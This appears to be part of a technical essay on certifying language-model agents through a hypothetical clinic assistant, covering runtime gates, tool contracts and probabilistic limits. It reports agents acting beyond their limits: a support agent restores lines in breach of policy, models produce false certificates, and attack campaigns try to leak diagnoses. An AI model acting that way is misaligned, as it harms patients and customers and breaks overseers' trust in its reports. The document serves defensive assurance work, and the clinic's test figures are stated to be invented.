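Other designs check the agent's actions. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), an agent tidies a user's notes by deleting old drafts. It may delete a file only if the file exists, is more than 30 days old, belongs to the user and is in the permitted folder. Software checks these conditions before the deletion and confirms afterwards that the file is gone. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies contracts to the whole sequence of an agent's tool calls. A contract can require a response to some event, and it stays open until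 the response arrives. Both designs check one run at a time, so neither could certify that a diagnosis has no influence on a letter.

How software combines the conditions also matters. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes allowing an action only if every mandatory condition is true, with "unknown" counting as a failure. In tests on a coding agent's file changes, this rule admitted none of the 63 planted faults it should have blocked. A weighted risk score, using example settings from one vendor's documentation, admitted 56 of them because a good result on one condition could make up for a bad result on another.

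But Zabolotnii had written those faults as well as the checks. When a model from another company wrote new cases without seeing the checks, the strict rule admitted 35 of 79 faults, or 16 of 62 after leaving out those the checks weren't meant to catch. Even with strict logic, a certificate can't account for a condition that nobody thought to include.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) comes closest to what the clinic needs. It separates three kinds of claim: an exact claim about every run, a clean result on a named set of tests, and an upper limit on a failure rate. Its example uses 456 recorded conversations with a telephone company's support agent. Policy forbade the agent to restore a line after seeing that its contract had ended. The agent saw an ended contract in 32 conversations and restored the line in 30 of them. The benchmark scored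 22 of those 30 as successes.

Huang then replayed the 30 calls through a gate that enforces the rule, and the gate refused all of them. The rule holds exactly when the system includes the gate, but the same agent breaks it without one. Huang defines a system to include its model, prompt, procedures, tools, permissions and environment, so these are two different systems, and evidence about one can't be used for the other.

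*GenOS* (2026) proposes a certificate to accompany a new prompt, model or tool in systems that write code. The certificate marks each check as sound, as having a known limit on false acceptances, or as unsupported. The last label is useful because it lets the certificate's writer admit that evidence is missing.

### The clinic's flags, rewritten

After the changes described in earlier sections, the clinic's assistant uses stored web pages and runs translation on the clinic's own machines, and software chooses the address for every message. The table shows the four original flags beside the entries that replace them. The read-only flag needs three entries, because "no harm" covered changes to records, the people who receive them, and the content of letters.

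| Old flag | What people read into it | New entry | What the entry guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database read-only | The assistant can look at records but can do no harm with them | Database | Nothing the assistant sends through its database account changes an appointment or a clinical entry |
| | | Recipients | Record text goes only to the model provider, the logged-in patient, clinic staff and, in letters, the patient's employer |
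| | | Letters | A letter to an employer reveals nothing about a diagnosis beyond what the return date and work restriction reveal |
| No retention by the model provider | No copy of a patient's data remains outside the clinic group | Retention | The provider does not store this project's prompts and responses after answering, except content that it flags or must keep by law |
| Scope limited to one clinic | The assistant's work affects that clinic's patients and nobody else | Scope | Every patient record the database returns belongs to the logged-in patient, or to someone for whom the clinic lists her as guardian |
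| Human approval before any change | A person has understood and agreed to every change | Approval | No appointment changes through the booking program unless a logged-in receptionist has approved that exact change on a screen the assistant did not write |

The second table gives the rest of each entry. The test results are invented, and M1 stands for the exact model version the clinic tested.

| Entry | What enforces it | Paths left open | Premise about the model | What cancels it |
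|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | An account without write rights | Staff or patients may act on what the assistant writes | None | New rights, stored functions or connections |
| Recipients | A fixed tool list, addresses from the session, plain-text replies | A recipient may pass the text on | None | Any tool or setting that could send data elsewhere |
| Letters | Software picks the address and stops reading an employer's messages after 15 in a day | The wording of the letter | M1 adds nothing about the diagnosis. No leaks in 3,000 different ordinary requests (limit 0.1%) or in 300 attack campaigns of 15 attempts (limit 1%) | A new model, prompt, tool, tool description or source of notes; a confirmed leak; 90 days |
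| Retention | A contract, with the excluded features switched off | Copies in mailboxes and in the clinic's own logs | None | A new model, feature or set of terms; a court order |
| Scope | A signed credential that the database applies to every table | The patient's own record can reach any permitted recipient | None | A new table, or a change to the login or guardian list |
| Approval | The booking program | A receptionist may approve a wrong change | None | A change to the approval screen or to who may approve |

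Five of the six entries need no premise about the model, though retention still depends on the provider keeping its promise, which the clinic can't enforce. The Letters entry contains the only statistical premise. Its limits are based on the number of different requests, excluding repeats. Huang does the same with 114 telephone tasks that the agent attempted four times each. Counting each task once instead of four times raises the upper limit for a rule with no violations from 0.66% to 2.6%.

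The clinic can now define three modes, ranked like the baler's guarantees:

- Full service = Database AND Recipients AND Retention AND Scope AND Approval AND Letters
- Service without letters = Database AND Recipients AND Retention AND Scope AND Approval
- Contact form = always available

The contact form passes a patient's message to staff without using a model, so it needs none of the entries.

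### A new tool joins the session

An engineer adds a tool that reads scanned hospital letters from the database. The tool runs on the clinic's machines with no network access and uses the assistant's existing account and credential. All four original flags would still be true, and the old start-up program would have opened the session as usual.

The new program first checks the components that don't depend on any others. The database rejects a test write and applies the credential to the table of scans, which an engineer has checked and added to the Scope entry. The booking program still rejects unapproved changes, and the provider's settings match the certificate. Recipients holds because the new tool cannot send anything out. But the tool list no longer matches the one in the Letters entry. M1 had no scans in its input when it wrote its 3,000 test letters, and hospital letters contain many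 diagnoses. The Letters entry therefore lapses. The function for full service returns false and the next one down returns true, so the program removes the letter tool from the session. Patients can still move appointments and ask questions, and staff write the letters until the clinic has repeated its test with the new tool.

An outside company's route planner would have been worse, because the model could put record text into a request for directions. Recipients would therefore lapse as well, leaving only the contact form. The sensible response would be to keep the route planner out of the session.

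Software can do most of this comparison. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) stores a fingerprint of each tool's approved specification and checks every call against a contract. It detected all 35 faults in a set of 45 artificial cases and blocked none of the 10 safe ones. However, it checks the fingerprints only when it starts, so a later change to a specification goes unnoticed until it restarts. It also can't detect when a supplier changes what a tool does but leaves its description alone. For tools that outsiders run, the clinic would need them to promise notice before any change, and would have to trust them to keep that promise.

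A check at the start of a session is not enough, because the tool list can change while the session is open. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI insurance agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 by itself. It approves $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when given but no longer justifies the payment. The paper's controller records every fact behind an approval, withdraws permission when one of those facts changes, and checks again immediately before the action.

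In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the controller identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It stopped 14 of the approved actions in time and compensated for the other one. The replay shows how the method behaves, but it doesn't show that the method beats other designs, because the comparison system never reconsidered an approval.

Under their rules, restoring an old value does not make an old permission valid again. If the clinic's engineer removes the scan reader an hour later, the tested configuration is back and new letters can go out under the old entry. But the program should discard any letter the assistant drafted during that hour, because it may contain something from a scan.

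Bensalem and colleagues would prefer a guarantee to weaken gradually as conditions drift from the tested ones, rather than drop a whole level at once. That requires a measure of how far one behaviour is from another. Engineers have such measures for speed and distance, but Bensalem and colleagues concede that nobody has one for the meaning of text. Fixed steps are the safer choice until such a measure exists.

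### Refuse, accept or narrow

An assessor can sign the five enforced entries after checking the mechanisms. The Letters entry calls for a decision.

Refusing a conditional certificate makes sense if a single leak could do lasting damage, such as a patient losing her job. The evidence that the model withstands attackers is also thin. A limit of 1% per campaign would allow two successes in 200 campaigns, and an attacker might find a method that the testers never tried. Every new model also needs a new test, and a small clinic may not manage that upkeep. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the difficulties of keeping a safety case current as a system changes, including the volume of evidence and the lack of common standards and tools.

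Some of the systems an assessor refuses to certify will be safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any certification method that never passes an unsafe agent must fail to certify some safe one. The theorem is about the set of all possible agents, so it doesn't show that any particular agent can't be certified, and an assessor shouldn't cite it as a reason to refuse M1.

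Accepting the entry with its numerical limit is reasonable if the harm is moderate and the alternative is no better. At 10,000 letters a year, a limit of 0.1% allows up to ten leaks. If receptionists writing these letters by hand reveal too much in one letter out of 200, refusing the assistant would leave patients worse off. The clinic should check a sample of old letters to estimate the receptionists' error rate before anyone decides.

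A certificate becomes harder to accept as it relies on more of these premises. Huang shows that their limits add up, whether or not the failures are related, and so do the chances that a limit is wrong. Two premises with limits of 0.1% at 95% confidence give a combined limit of 0.2% at 90% confidence. Ten give a limit of 1% at only 50% confidence, which is of little use.

Narrowing the guarantee to what software enforces is the best choice where the work allows it. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) tested this on engineering designs, including 25 goals per model that were impossible to meet. When the model itself supplied the value to be certified, both models tested obtained a false certificate. When software derived the value from fixed inputs, neither did, even though the models differed in usefulness, with one completing 44 of 50 achievable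 designs and the other 33.

The clinic could do the same once doctors fill in the separate field for work restrictions. A program would write a standard letter from that field and the return date, so the Letters entry would need no premise about the model. The letters would be less flexible, and doctors would have one more field to fill in.

Narrowing the guarantee can also be a way of avoiding the problem. If the clinic deletes the Letters entry and keeps sending letters that the model writes, every remaining entry is true, but the patients are no safer. An assessor who accepts a narrower guarantee should insist that the clinic either close the path the guarantee no longer covers or show who is responsible for it.

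### Can a true-or-false certificate contain a probability?

Someone who works with ConSerts might object that a 0.1% limit doesn't belong in this logic. Once the program combines Letters and Database with "and", a measured tendency looks the same as an enforced rule, and people will again infer more from "true" than it supports.

Bensalem and colleagues agree that true-or-false certification is preferable where it is achievable. They argue that it isn't achievable for a whole system that contains a language model, because the same instruction can lead to different plans. In their own design, a runtime check still gives a yes or no in each case, and the probability describes how often the guarantee holds over many cases. The clinic's program can work the same way. Instead of predicting whether a particular letter will leak, it can give a true-or-false answer to whether a current test exists,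 for this exact model, prompt and tool list, with an upper limit of 0.1% or less.

Machinery certificates already contain judgements about frequency. The guarantee that the baler won't move off by itself must meet a stricter integrity level where bystanders are present for 1–10% of the operating time than where they are present for 0.1–1%. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, sets target failure rates for equipment in continuous use, and the third of its four levels requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. A controller that meets its target counts as "true" in a ConSert, even though it may fail one day.

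The comparison only partly supports the clinic. Those rates mostly describe hardware that breaks at random. For design faults in software, the same standard relies on rules about how engineers develop and check the software. A model's leak is more like a design fault, since the same wording may trigger it again and an attacker can search for that wording. The limit for ordinary requests is therefore much better supported than the limit for attacks.

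In contracts for machine-learning components, *CUBICS* (2026) states a separate probability for each situation, such as a kind of weather or lighting, records how uncertain each probability is, and updates the probabilities during operation. The clinic could use the letters that staff check each month to update its limit for ordinary requests. The start-up program could also display "measured, at most 0.1%" for Letters and "enforced" for Database, so that a manager who sees six true values knows which one depends on a test of the model.
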